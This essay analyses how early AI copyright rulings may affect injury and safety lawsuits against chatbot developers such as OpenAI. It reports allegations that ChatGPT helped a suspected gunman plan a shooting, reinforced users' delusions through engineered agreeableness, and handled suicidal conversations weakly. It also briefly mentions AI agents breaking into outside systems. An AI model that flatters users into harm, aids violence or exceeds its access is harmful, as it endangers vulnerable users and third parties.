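# How early AI copyright precedents may shape later liability for safety harms

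## Copyright suits, injury suits and how a ruling in one reaches the other

Generative AI companies face two main kinds of lawsuit in the United States. In copyright suits, authors, newspapers, record labels and film studios say that a company copied their work without permission, to train a model or in the model's output. In injury suits, families, shooting victims and state attorneys general say that a chatbot contributed to a suicide, an attack or some other harm. The copyright suits came first and are further along in the courts. How far their outcomes will influence the injury suits depends on how much the two kinds of suit have in common. Two cases against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, give a fair idea of how much they share.

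GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics that its models could reproduce almost word for word. According to *AI and copyright*, a survey of the rulings up to mid-2026 by the law firm Clifford Chance, the court concluded from this near-verbatim output that the model had stored the lyrics, roughly as a compressed file stores a picture with some detail lost. The court also held that this kind of storage fell outside the exception that lets companies mine text for training.

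The other comes from Florida. In May 2026 the widow of a man who died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI. Prosecutors believe the accused gunman got advice from ChatGPT on the place, time and weapon, Martin (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan a mass shooting*. The widow alleges that the chatbot reinforced the gunman's beliefs and that OpenAI failed to flag the conversations for human review, according to News4JAX's *Family sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped Florida State shooter plan attack* (2026). OpenAI denies wrongdoing. It says ChatGPT provided publicly available information, according to KSL's *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for helping plan a school shooting*.

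A judge in either case would want to know whether the words appeared because of OpenAI, which trained the model and runs the service, or because of the user who typed the request. The judge would also ask what OpenAI knew beforehand about this sort of output, and whether a filter or a human reviewer could have stopped it. The relevant facts overlap a good deal, but the law treats them differently. A songwriter has a complete claim once an unlawful copy exists, and does not have to show that OpenAI was careless. The widow has to connect the output to a killing that another person carried out.

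### How many suits there are

Plaintiffs had filed 138 copyright suits against AI companies in US courts by 29 August 2026, up from 65 in early December 2025 and 90 in March 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026), a law professor's tracker. These totals overstate the number of separate disputes, because the tracker counts every case filed, even when a judge later merges it with others, and includes a few that plaintiffs dropped. About a dozen of the best-known suits, including those of the Authors Guild and the New York Times, are together before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted material is lawful, and that in November he accepted 56 briefs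 from outsiders on the question.

Injury suits are harder to count. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) listed 13 product liability suits as of 7 November 2025, eight against OpenAI and five against Character.AI and Google. In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI for joint handling, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 by 1 December 2026.

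Nine states have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued first, in June, and eight more followed on a single day in October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Adding the nine state suits and the widow's federal case to the 33 gives at least 43 against OpenAI alone in early December 2026. This is a rough minimum, since it leaves out other defendants and most other courts, and the 33 comes from one small local outlet. That figure is consistent with Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), which reported "dozens" of private suits in mid-October.

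AI copyright and injury suits both appear to have grown since January 2026, although the litigator James Rubinowitz published an article that month headlined *AI lawsuits shift from copyright to human harm*. The number of copyright suits has nearly doubled since then and is still about three times the known number of injury suits against OpenAI.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Copyright law distinguishes the party that copies from the party that helps. A party infringes directly by making or distributing the copy itself. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the infringer meant harm, or even knew that the work had an owner. US courts do usually require volitional conduct, meaning some act by the defendant that caused the particular copy to be made. On this view, when a customer copies a book on a photocopier, the customer makes the copy, not the machine's owner.

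Secondary infringement is liability for someone else's copying, and it has two main forms. Vicarious infringement applies to a party that profits directly from the copying and has the right and ability to stop it. Contributory infringement requires a more active role in causing the copying. Since the Supreme Court's March 2026 decision in Cox v. Sony, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

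A company that did copy can still win by proving fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, and especially whether it is "transformative", which means that it has a new purpose or a new character;
- the nature of the work, since a novel gets stronger protection than a technical manual;
- how much of the work the defendant took;
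- the effect of the use on the market for the work.

Two federal judges in California have accepted this defence for the training of general-purpose language models, for rather different reasons.

Negligence is the general law of carelessness. The plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care and failed to meet it, that the failure caused the injury, and that the injury is of a kind for which courts award damages. Causation is usually the difficult part. The plaintiff has to show both that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's failure and that the connection between the two is close enough for a court to think it fair to hold the defendant responsible. Another person's crime or a suicide can weaken that connection.

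Under strict product liability, a maker pays when a defect in its product injures someone, however careful the maker was. The defect may lie in how the maker built one item, in the design that all the items share, or in a missing warning. In Raine, one of the suits against OpenAI, the plaintiffs allege a design defect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) summarises their argument that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. But the doctrine covers products and generally not services, and Focal News reports that OpenAI has told the California court that ChatGPT is a service. The Florida widow is suing over negligence as well as defects. News4JAX lists her claims as including negligence, gross negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

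Two federal statutes from the 1990s protect online services from some of this liability, and people often confuse them. Section 230, from 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so a discussion forum normally isn't liable for a libel that one of its members posts. But a service that is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing information is itself an "information content provider" under the statute and has no immunity for that information.

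The safe harbours of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 apply only to copyright. They cover four activities: transmitting material, caching it, storing it for users and helping people search for it. *Talkin’ ’Bout AI Generation*, by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, discusses each in turn. A service that meets the conditions, such as taking down infringing material when notified, doesn't owe damages for its users' infringement.

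Congress excluded intellectual property claims from Section 230, so courts have never had to apply it to copyright claims against AI companies, and no copyright ruling settles whether a chatbot's answer is information provided by "someone else". Judges in the injury suits may have to decide that question early. FITSNews reported that the Florida plaintiffs argue OpenAI is not a passive publisher because it actively develops what ChatGPT produces. A copyright judge may well have views on who made an output, but will have formed them under a different statute.

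### From the training data to the answer

In a training claim, the plaintiff alleges that the wrong was in building the model, while an output claim concerns what the model produced for a user. Copyright owners and injured people can bring either kind, though they divide their efforts between the two differently. Lee and colleagues break the making of an AI output into eight stages, and a simplified version of those stages, applied to ChatGPT, shows where each kind of claim attaches.

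OpenAI starts by collecting text. Authors in the Manhattan litigation allege that it downloaded books from "shadow libraries" (online collections of pirated copies), and in October 2025 Judge Stein refused to strike those allegations. This is the clearest kind of training claim, since the alleged wrong is over before any training begins. Injury plaintiffs make few claims about this stage. The closest claim is a privacy complaint, a proposed class action from October 2026 over OpenAI's acquisition of children's data.

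Next, in the main training step, software runs through the collected text and adjusts the model's numerical settings until it predicts the next piece of text well. This usually involves making further copies, and most of the copyright fight is about this step. Developers then train the model again, on a smaller scale, to shape how it answers people. The injury plaintiffs do have a claim about this later training, but it concerns how agreeable the model is, which doesn't matter to copyright owners. The eight states argue that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging, and that it used the resulting trust to reinforce users' delusions, Newsroom America reports.

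Training produces a model, which is a very large file of numbers, and one copyright question is whether that file is itself an illegal copy. The Munich court's finding about stored lyrics suggests that it is. In Getty Images v Stability AI, the English High Court found on the evidence before it that an image model did not store its training pictures and so was not an infringing copy. There isn't really a matching injury claim, because a model does no harm until someone uses it.

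OpenAI next releases the model as a service, with filters, an age rating and advertising. Filters matter in copyright cases because they can stop a memorised passage from reaching a user. The injury plaintiffs' failure-to-warn claims concern this stage, as does the states' main charge, that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states cite the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings as part of a façade.

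Finally, ChatGPT answers a user's prompt. If the answer is a song lyric or a long stretch of a novel, the copyright owner has a claim based on that output. Judge Stein let the authors' output claims proceed in October 2025. Victims' families also have an output claim if ChatGPT gives advice on carrying out a shooting and a shooting follows.

Copyright and injury claims differ mainly in timing. A copyright claim over training can be brought as soon as the copying is done. However recklessly a company trained its model, a family has no negligence or product claim until some output reaches a person and harm follows. States don't have to wait for an injury, because consumer protection laws let them sue over a false promise of safety itself. In the injury suits, training and output tend to be two parts of a single claim, with the training as the alleged fault and the output as the way it caused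 harm. The leading US copyright rulings so far are mostly about training alone, so a lawyer who wants to use them in an injury case starts with rulings on the part of the claim that matters less to the family.

Copyright claims about training and claims about output can overlap. Clifford Chance observes that some courts have entertained arguments that treat everything from training to output as one process, and Lee and colleagues point out that whether an output is fair use can depend on how the company assembled its training data.

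### How a copyright ruling can reach an injury case

A judge has to follow a ruling only if it comes from a higher court in the same system and answers the same question of law. Copyright is federal law, while negligence and product liability are mostly state law, over which each state's highest court has final authority. Even a Supreme Court decision that training is fair use would therefore not bind any court on the elements of a wrongful death claim.

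A ruling in a copyright suit could bind a court hearing a safety suit if the copyright plaintiff also brought a claim under state law. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, Getty Images' American suit against Stability AI includes a count under California's Unfair Competition Law alongside its copyright counts. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same statute in a suit by four organisations against five AI developers over the dangers of their most advanced models. If the federal appeals court for the western states ruled on Getty's count, federal trial judges in California would have to follow its reading of the statute until the state's own courts said otherwise. Copyright rulings will rarely come closer to binding a court in a safety suit, but the four organisations filed in San Francisco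 Superior Court, a state court that could disregard the ruling completely.

Far more often, a lawyer will offer a copyright ruling as a persuasive analogy. In Bartz v. Anthropic, a suit by book authors, Judge William Alsup gave weight to the filters between the model and the public. A developer in an injury case could likewise ask the court to judge the whole service, including its safeguards, rather than the model alone. Alsup also compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. Two days later Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same federal district, rejected that comparison as inapt in a case about the same defence. Since judges can disagree about an analogy even within copyright law, lawyers can't count on one persuading a court in an injury case.

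The analogy is stronger where the two doctrines developed from the same idea. Judges based contributory infringement on the old common-law principle that a person who knowingly helps another to do wrong should share the liability. Aiding and abetting, which in injury law means knowingly giving substantial help to someone else's wrong, grew from the same principle. Florida accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. After Cox v. Sony, OpenAI can argue that the Supreme Court has shown how narrow this kind of liability ought to be, and that a Florida judge should read the state's claim just as narrowly. The judge would be free to refuse, but this argument is stronger than a comparison with schoolchildren.

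A copyright case can also settle a fact for later suits. Under issue preclusion, a company that contested a factual question and lost may be unable to contest it again, even against a new opponent. This applies only if the fact is the same, the parties actually contested it, the court decided it in a final judgment, and the outcome depended on it. Suppose a final judgment in Manhattan rested on a finding that OpenAI could, by a certain date, detect and block a given kind of output as ChatGPT produced it. A family whose case depended on that same ability at that same date could ask the California court to treat the point as settled.

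The effect of copyright rulings on injury suits is still hypothetical. Clifford Chance found no final US decision on liability in any generative AI copyright case by mid-2026. Anthropic settled Bartz for at least $1.5 billion, and a settlement normally decides no facts. The Bartz ruling's line about a trained model retaining "compressed" copies of books would not help in a later suit either, because Judge Alsup only assumed it for the sake of argument.

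Evidence and arguments can pass from one lawsuit to another without a final ruling. In October 2025 a magistrate judge in the Manhattan litigation held that OpenAI had waived attorney-client privilege, the right to keep legal advice secret, over its reasons for deleting two sets of pirated books. Internal messages disclosed this way could interest other plaintiffs, but courts commonly restrict their use outside the case, and an injury lawyer would probably have to ask for them.

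Some law firms already pursue both copyright and safety claims against AI companies. Edelson (2026), a plaintiffs' firm, says that it files both injury and copyright suits. Lieff Cabraser, which represented the authors in Bartz, now invites people harmed by a chatbot to get in touch, on a page called *AI Chatbot Dangers*. Platkin LLP, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in June 2026 on behalf of nearly 400 local newspapers (Copyhype, 2026), is also counsel in the four organisations' safety suit. This overlap shows that expertise moves between the two kinds of suit, but not that documents do. The safety complaint opens with public press reports of AI agents breaking into outside computer systems.

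## Three views of what the copyright rulings will do

Commentators have written a lot about what the copyright rulings mean for copyright, but very little about what they mean for a family suing over a death. Their arguments still suggest three different predictions: the rulings will protect developers against injury claims, expose them to more, or make hardly any difference. Nobody seems to have defended any of these in full. One law professor stated the first in a single sentence, and one family's lawyers have acted on half of the second. The third is mostly an inference from how injury lawyers and judges already work.

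### Protection

The day after the Supreme Court decided Cox v. Sony, Mann wrote in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider* that he could imagine the decision "getting play in the disputes to come about errant AI actors". He reasoned that nobody "intentionally" designs such systems to stray. Under Cox, an internet provider is liable for its customers' copying only if it intended that copying. A chatbot's developer can likewise say it never intended the chatbot to help anyone plan a killing.

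Lyons (2026), in *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, compares Cox with the 1984 case in which the Supreme Court protected Sony from liability for what people recorded on its Betamax video recorder. Sony had no further dealings with buyers after the sale. Cox, an internet provider, deals with its subscribers every month and could in theory monitor them, but the Court protected it too. This matters for AI because a chatbot's developer also has a continuing relationship with its users. Lyons expects developers to escape contributory liability when users generate infringing material on their own initiative, unless the developer designed or marketed the system for that.

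Lyons accepts that Cox covers only contributory copyright claims and doesn't create an intent requirement for other kinds of claim, a point Justice Sonia Sotomayor made in her separate opinion. But he thinks the decision stands for a broader principle, that liability should generally rest with whoever is directly responsible for the harm. If a judge in an injury case agreed, liability would generally fall on a gunman rather than the company whose chatbot he used, just as it would fall on a music pirate rather than his internet provider. This principle is Lyons's own, though, and isn't in the holding.

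Others who welcomed the Cox ruling have defended parts of the same position. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed a brief supporting Cox. In an interview reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court's Cox Ruling Reshapes Copyright Fight* (2026), its legal director, Corynne McSherry, said that large language models "do all kinds of things" and "are not infringement machines." Her interviewer, Drew Clark, replied that it "strains common sense" to call the user the infringer when the model holds the repository of data. McSherry answered that people use all kinds of tools to make copies, and that the toolmaker isn't liable for it.

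Anthropic went further when music publishers sued it over lyrics that its model Claude had produced. It argued that the publishers, as the users, had caused those copies themselves by prompting for them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic hits back at music publishers in AI copyright lawsuit*. Techdirt's *Copyright Liability On LLMs Should Mostly Fall On The Prompter* proposes a general rule along these lines, modelled on the Betamax decision. A developer could likewise argue in an injury case that the person who asked for help with an attack produced the plan and that the chatbot was the instrument.

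Edward Lee, a law professor who keeps a running count of AI copyright suits, gives the most thorough defense of the argument from innovation. He sees fair use as the way American copyright law makes room for new technology without waiting for Congress. He cites Google's scanning of millions of books to build a search engine, and a games company's copying of Sega's console code to make its own games compatible. Courts found both to be fair use because the copying served to create something new, and he thinks AI training belongs in the same category. He also points out that Hollywood fought the video recorder and then profited greatly from selling films on tape.

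By his figures, The New York Times alone could claim between $7.5 billion and $300 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, and up to $1.5 trillion if the infringement was wilful. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in September 2025, when he was writing. He adds that the United States is competing with China for the lead in AI. A judge who has considered these stakes in a copyright case might well hesitate before approving a broad theory of liability in the next AI case, whatever its subject.

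But a single wrongful death suit doesn't threaten a company on anything like that scale, so the argument is weaker for injury claims than for copyright claims. Edward Lee also insists that courts judge each use of a work separately, so training can be fair use even if a particular output infringes. His theory therefore helps developers most with training, which matters less to an injured family.

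Some evidence suggests that ideas about secondary liability move between fields of law. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided Hikma v. Amarin, a patent dispute between drug companies, and drew on its 2005 copyright decision about the file-sharing company Grokster to explain what counts as encouraging infringement. Goldman (2026) quotes the passage in *Quick Comments on the SCOTUS Cox v. Sony Ruling*. But patent and copyright law are closely related. Both are federal intellectual property law, and in Cox itself EFF had urged the Court to borrow in the other direction, from patent law. State injury law is much further from copyright law than patent law is.

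The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, disputes even modest extensions of Cox. It reads the decision as applying only to internet providers that don't copy, distribute or host infringing material. On that reading, the decision doesn't help a company whose own model generates the text, in copyright or any other area of law. Goldman, who likes the outcome, expects "substantial confusion" in the lower courts because part of the test is new, and expects copyright owners to spend heavily on weakening it. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) found that a handful of trial courts had applied the decision by June, all in copyright disputes, including one against the chipmaker NVIDIA.

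### Exposure

The second view depends more on what AI companies tell courts than on what courts hold. To win copyright cases, the companies tend to argue that their outputs are new and that they can block any that aren't. Both arguments are useful to someone suing over an injury.

The music generators Suno and Udio have made the first argument explicitly. TechSpot quotes Suno's position that copying is fair when it happens out of public view and serves to create "an ultimately non-infringing new product". Both companies deny that their models stitch together samples of existing recordings. A lawyer for a grieving family could use the same reasoning against a chatbot developer. If a chatbot's answers are new, the developer's system composed them, which makes it harder for the developer to argue under Section 230 that someone else provided the information. Nobody appears to have used a copyright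 filing to make this argument to a judge in an injury case.

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI could identify and stop dangerous conversations but chose not to use that ability for suicide and self-harm. As evidence of the ability, the complaint says that ChatGPT refuses to supply copyrighted material such as song lyrics and film scripts. It also says that ChatGPT declines requests for the full text of *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI, because the book is still under copyright.

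The Raines then cite a transcript from the Manhattan copyright litigation, dated 26 June 2025. According to their complaint, OpenAI said there that a later stage of training teaches ChatGPT to detect risky requests, and that the system "won't provide an answer, even if it theoretically could". The company listed blocked copyrighted material alongside refusals to give instructions for making poison. The Raines contrast this with OpenAI's written rules for the model. They allege that the rules told ChatGPT to refuse requests for copyrighted text outright, but to take only "extra care" in conversations about suicide.

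So material from a copyright case has already reached an injury case without any ruling. It would be just as useful to the Raines if OpenAI won in Manhattan as if it lost. How much it proves is uncertain, because OpenAI can point out that refusing to print a named book is much easier than recognising a crisis that builds up over months of conversation. The Raines' best answer is that the company described its safety training as covering dangerous requests in general, not only lyrics.

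### Lawsuits as a safety strategy

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI have a more strategic reason to want developers sued. They care less about which legal argument wins than about whether companies get used to paying for the damage their systems cause.

In *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance* (2023), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued for liability in general. He predicted that when a safety test raised a red flag at a major lab, people would hold meetings, adjust the model until the flag disappeared, and release it anyway. He thought a company that had already lost several expensive lawsuits over that mistake would behave differently. He proposed an organisation that would look for people with claims against AI companies, provide them with lawyers, and choose good test cases and friendly courts.

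His suggested cases included a class action over false statements by language models, a suit by a celebrity or politician over deepfakes, and a suit by companies whose staff had used AI to fake reports. He guessed that the last two would set the stronger precedents because in both, a user had clearly misused the model. A win for the plaintiffs would make it harder for a developer to blame the user, which is the opposite of the principle Lyons takes from Cox.

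One reader replied that it would be like making Adobe liable for teenagers who fake driving licences in Photoshop, and that carmakers don't pay whenever a drunk driver hits a tree. Wentworth answered two days later in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* (2023). He argued that liability isn't a ban, because a company whose product does more good than harm can pay the damages and carry on. He also argued that liability should usually fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. With enough users, some are certain to misuse a product, and in practice only the maker can do much to reduce the total amount of misuse. His main example was workers' compensation. Once the law required employers to pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault, they put safety devices on their machines and accident rates fell.

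A commenter objected that malice is a different problem from carelessness, which looks like the weak point in Wentworth's argument. A malicious user can prevent the harm simply by choosing not to cause it, while the maker has to defeat someone who adapts to every safeguard. Wentworth partly conceded, and suggested that the maker should pay the victims and then recover the money from the culprit. In the suits against OpenAI, his reasoning fits a suicide better than it fits the Florida shooting, because in a suicide the user is vulnerable and the company may be the only party able to step in.

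Remmelt Ellen, an organiser in the AI safety movement, argued in 2023 that people worried about AI should fund creators' copyright lawsuits, which were not among Wentworth's test cases. He reasoned that new laws might take a year or two, while courts could enforce copyright straight away, and that general-purpose models depend on huge quantities of other people's work. He also argued that companies can lobby to weaken a regulation but can only try not to lose a lawsuit. He compared the plan to the work of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that sued one coal plant after another over whatever violations it could find. Under his plan, creators' suits would be a template for later ones over working conditions, product safety and pollution.

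The most damaging reply was about precedent. A commenter argued that losing a suit can weaken later ones, as the commenter believed had happened to the Federal Trade Commission after its failed cases against technology companies. Ellen agreed. He said that an early American suit over the image generator Stable Diffusion had contained technical mistakes, such as describing its outputs as "mosaics", and that he wanted to prepare a European case slowly for this reason. Later rulings fit both the commenter's warning and Ellen's interest in a European case. Two federal judges in California have accepted fair use for training, which every developer can now cite, while GEMA won its case in Munich.

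Other objections were about whether the plan would make AI safer. Lawsuits follow harm, so they work better against a system that does steady damage than against one that suddenly becomes dangerous, perhaps before its release. Some people feared that nuisance suits would alienate sympathetic staff inside the labs. Others noted that royalties might satisfy the artists without reducing the dangers. A supporter replied by analogy that an environmental group trying to stop a coal plant should back the neighbours who are suing over their view, because the plant may never be built if they win.

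The analogy fails if developers can simply pay, and so far they can. Anthropic had recently raised $13 billion when it agreed to its $1.5 billion settlement with authors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Settlement Has Historic Implications* (2025). Wentworth's own theory also counts against Ellen's plan. Liability gives a company a reason to reduce whatever it is held liable for, which in a copyright suit is copying. The company will buy licences and improve its lyric filter, but neither helps a suicidal teenager. Wentworth also objects to damages that exceed the actual harm, because they work like a ban, and American copyright law allows awards per work that needn't match the owner's loss. His argument supports injury suits but gives little support to copyright suits. Ellen's best evidence is probably the Raines' use of the Manhattan transcript, which suggests that a copyright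 suit can accidentally help a safety suit.

Commentators also disagree about injury suits. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* argues that developers of the most advanced models should pay for harm even when they were careful, as the law already requires of people who use dynamite. An article in Lawfare gives injury law an important but "subsidiary" role and favors regulation if only one were possible. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* warns that judges without technical expertise could shape AI in ways nobody intended.

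### Separation

The third view is that the copyright rulings will have little effect on liability for safety harms, because judges will decide each kind of claim under its own rules. Fair use illustrates the difference between federal copyright law and state injury law, since none of its four factors concerns product safety.

Injury lawyers mostly act as if this view were correct. The plaintiffs in the chatbot cases rely on what *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* calls "familiar tort doctrines" (tort is the general law of civil wrongs). Scholars do much the same. Ramakrishnan, for example, compares negligence with strict liability for AI developers. The hard questions in these suits often have no counterpart in the copyright cases. Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* discusses one of them, which is how far the constitutional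 protection of speech limits claims over a chatbot's words.

Judges look to injury law too, even when the product is software. In Neville v. Snap, parents sued over fatal and near-fatal fentanyl overdoses after their children bought drugs through Snapchat. The California court let them argue that the app was a defective product and drew on a 1940s case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, according to Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads*. The older case was useful because the court had explained why a maker should bear the cost of injuries that consumers can't guard against.

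The suit against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, is a closer test because it involved aiding and abetting. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* reports that the court let that claim go forward against Google, which had supplied cloud computing and specialised chips, because it considered this more than a generic business service. The court ruled before Cox, so the case can't show whether a judge who had read Cox would have been as willing to let the claim proceed. Plaintiffs could cite Sotomayor's separate opinion in Cox, though only one other justice joined it. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) notes that she would have kept broader forms of secondary liability available even in copyright law.

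The separation view is strongest on questions that injury law has already answered. It is weaker where judges lack a good precedent, because they then borrow from other areas of law, as the Supreme Court did in Hikma. The separation view is only about legal rules, so it is compatible with the second view, which is about evidence. State courts could ignore every copyright ruling about AI and still read the transcript that the Raines cited. The protection view is harder to reconcile with the separation view because it requires judges to apply a principle from copyright law to injury cases.

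The three views lead to different answers on seven questions:

- Did the early rulings on internet platforms spread from one field of law to another?
- Does a right to train on copyrighted work protect a developer whose model turns out to be dangerous?
- Who makes an AI output, the developer or the user?
- Is a company liable because it knew that some people would misuse its service?
- Can a court treat a harmful output as a defect in the product's design?
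- What do a developer's safeguards and its stored chat records prove in court?
- Will legislatures settle the matter before the courts do?

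## What became of the early rulings on internet platforms

In the 1990s, American judges had to decide who was liable for what people posted online. Two libel cases came first, and a copyright case followed within months of the second. We can therefore check whether judges in one field borrowed their answers from the other, and how long those answers lasted. This history is a limited test of the three views, because there were only a handful of cases and Congress stepped in before the courts had finished.

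### Two libel cases and a copyright case

Under libel law, someone who repeats a false accusation is normally as liable as the person who first made it, so a newspaper is liable for libelous letters it prints. A bookshop or library, however, is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what the libelous book said. Early online services didn't obviously belong in either group.

CompuServe offered its subscribers thousands of publications by computer, including Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism that an outside firm wrote and uploaded. In April 1990 Rumorville allegedly called a new rival a "start-up scam", and the rival's owners sued CompuServe. In Cubby v. CompuServe (1991), a federal court in Manhattan gave judgment for CompuServe on the libel claim. The court found that CompuServe had no chance to review the newsletter before it went up, and no more control over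 it than a newsstand would have. Seltzer's *Too Much Speech or Not Enough?* reprints the opinion for students of internet law.

The court in Cubby relied on Smith v. California (1959), in which the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. An idea from criminal obscenity law could help decide a civil libel suit because the First Amendment limits both kinds of law. The lawyer Mike Godwin pointed out that Cubby didn't bind courts elsewhere but might become a model because it was the first decision to address the issue directly.

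Four years later a New York state judge ruled against an online service on rather different facts. Prodigy had at least two million subscribers, who posted about 60,000 messages a day. In October 1994 an anonymous user of its "Money Talk" board accused Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, of criminal fraud over a share offering. Prodigy had advertised itself as a family service and compared itself to a newspaper. Its software scanned messages for offensive language, and it had recruited "board leaders" who could delete them. The judge held in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (Ain, 1995) that these choices made Prodigy a publisher, with the same liability as a newspaper.

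Ain said that he fully agreed with Cubby and that bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookshops or libraries. Prodigy lost that status because it had tried to moderate its boards. He wasn't worried that other services would stop moderating in response, since he thought the market might reward a family service enough to cover the extra risk. Stratton Oakmont dropped its $200 million suit that October and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's attempt to overturn the ruling, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995).

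The copyright ruling came in November 1995. Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister who had become a critic of the church, had been posting its founder's writings to a discussion group on Usenet, a worldwide network of message boards. He connected through a small bulletin board that Thomas Klemesrud ran from home for about 500 users. The bulletin board reached the internet through Netcom, a large access provider. Both systems automatically copied each message and stored it, Klemesrud's for three days and Netcom's for eleven. The copyright owners asked Klemesrud and Netcom to cut Erlich off. Klemesrud asked for proof that they owned the texts. Netcom replied that it couldn't remove Erlich without removing Klemesrud's other users.

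In *Religious Tech. Center v. Netcom On-Line Comm*, federal judge Whyte (1995) ruled that Netcom had not infringed directly. He compared it to the owner of a copying machine that the public uses, and reasoned that if automatic copying were enough, every Usenet server operator in the world would be an infringer. Later courts built the volitional conduct rule on this part of his opinion. He also rejected vicarious liability, because Netcom charged a fixed fee and earned nothing extra from the infringement. But he refused to dismiss the contributory claim, because Netcom had received a letter about Erlich's postings and kept distributing them without looking at them. Netcom could be liable if the copyright owners proved that it knew or should have known of the infringement after receiving the letter.

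Whyte mentioned both libel cases in a footnote, mainly to say that copyright was different because it imposes strict liability. He gave little weight to Netcom's First Amendment argument because he thought fair use and other copyright rules already protected speech. He also disagreed with Ain's approach to moderation, at least for copyright. Netcom had suspended accounts more than a thousand times for other kinds of misconduct. Whyte treated this as evidence that it could control its users, but he wrote that a practice of stopping bad postings did not create a higher standard of care.

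Even so, Whyte reached a result close to Cubby. In both cases, a passive service was not liable unless it knew, or should have known, about the problem. Whyte reasoned from copyright cases about landlords, radio stations and copying machines. Similar outcomes in two fields are therefore weak evidence that one influenced the other. A judge in a future injury case who reaches a result that resembles a copyright ruling may simply have been thinking about similar facts.

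### What Congress did with them

Stratton Oakmont probably had more effect than either of the other two rulings, because people disliked it. After Cubby and Stratton, a service that ignored its message boards seemed safer than one that tried to clean them up. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that supports Section 230, calls this the "moderator's dilemma". It prompted two congressmen, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, to add an amendment to the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which became Section 230. According to the Digital Media Law Project, the House said explicitly that it meant to overturn Stratton. The federal statute was enacted less than a year after the state trial judge's ruling and set the opposite rule.

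Besides its rule about publishers, the amendment protected services that removed objectionable material in good faith. It made exceptions for some other laws, including federal criminal law, communications privacy law and intellectual property law. Because of the last exception, its protection covered libel claims but not copyright claims. The Supreme Court later struck down other parts of the Communications Decency Act, but Section 230 survived.

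Congress dealt with copyright two years later. In Netcom, Whyte had written that any new exemption for online services was a matter for Congress, not the courts. A government task force had already advised against one. It wanted to keep strict liability so that services had a reason to educate their users, buy insurance and develop screening technology.

In the DMCA of 1998, Congress chose a compromise. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes it as a balance between copyright owners, who feared mass copying, and technology companies, which feared that legal uncertainty would hold back innovation. A service that wanted protection had to adopt and apply a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Services that stored users' material also had to take down allegedly infringing material when notified.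 A service could choose not to meet these conditions and face any claims under ordinary copyright law without the protection.

Whyte's opinion seems to have influenced the DMCA. Digital Law Online, a treatise, describes the Act as codifying an understanding that Netcom and similar cases had produced. "Codifying" slightly overstates the connection, because Whyte had not required a service to have any policy on repeat infringers. But the takedown rules recognisably reflect his main idea, that a service's responsibility should begin when it learns of a particular infringement. Congress preferred that idea to the task force's advice. Courts also kept using the opinion, which EFF's *Religious Tech. Ctr. v. Netcom On Line Communications Servs* calls "widely followed".

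### How one appeals court settled the meaning of Section 230

Section 230 didn't mention distributors. If it only stopped courts from treating a service like a newspaper, the Cubby rule might still apply, and a service that ignored a complaint could be liable. This question was resolved in a lawsuit over a cruel prank.

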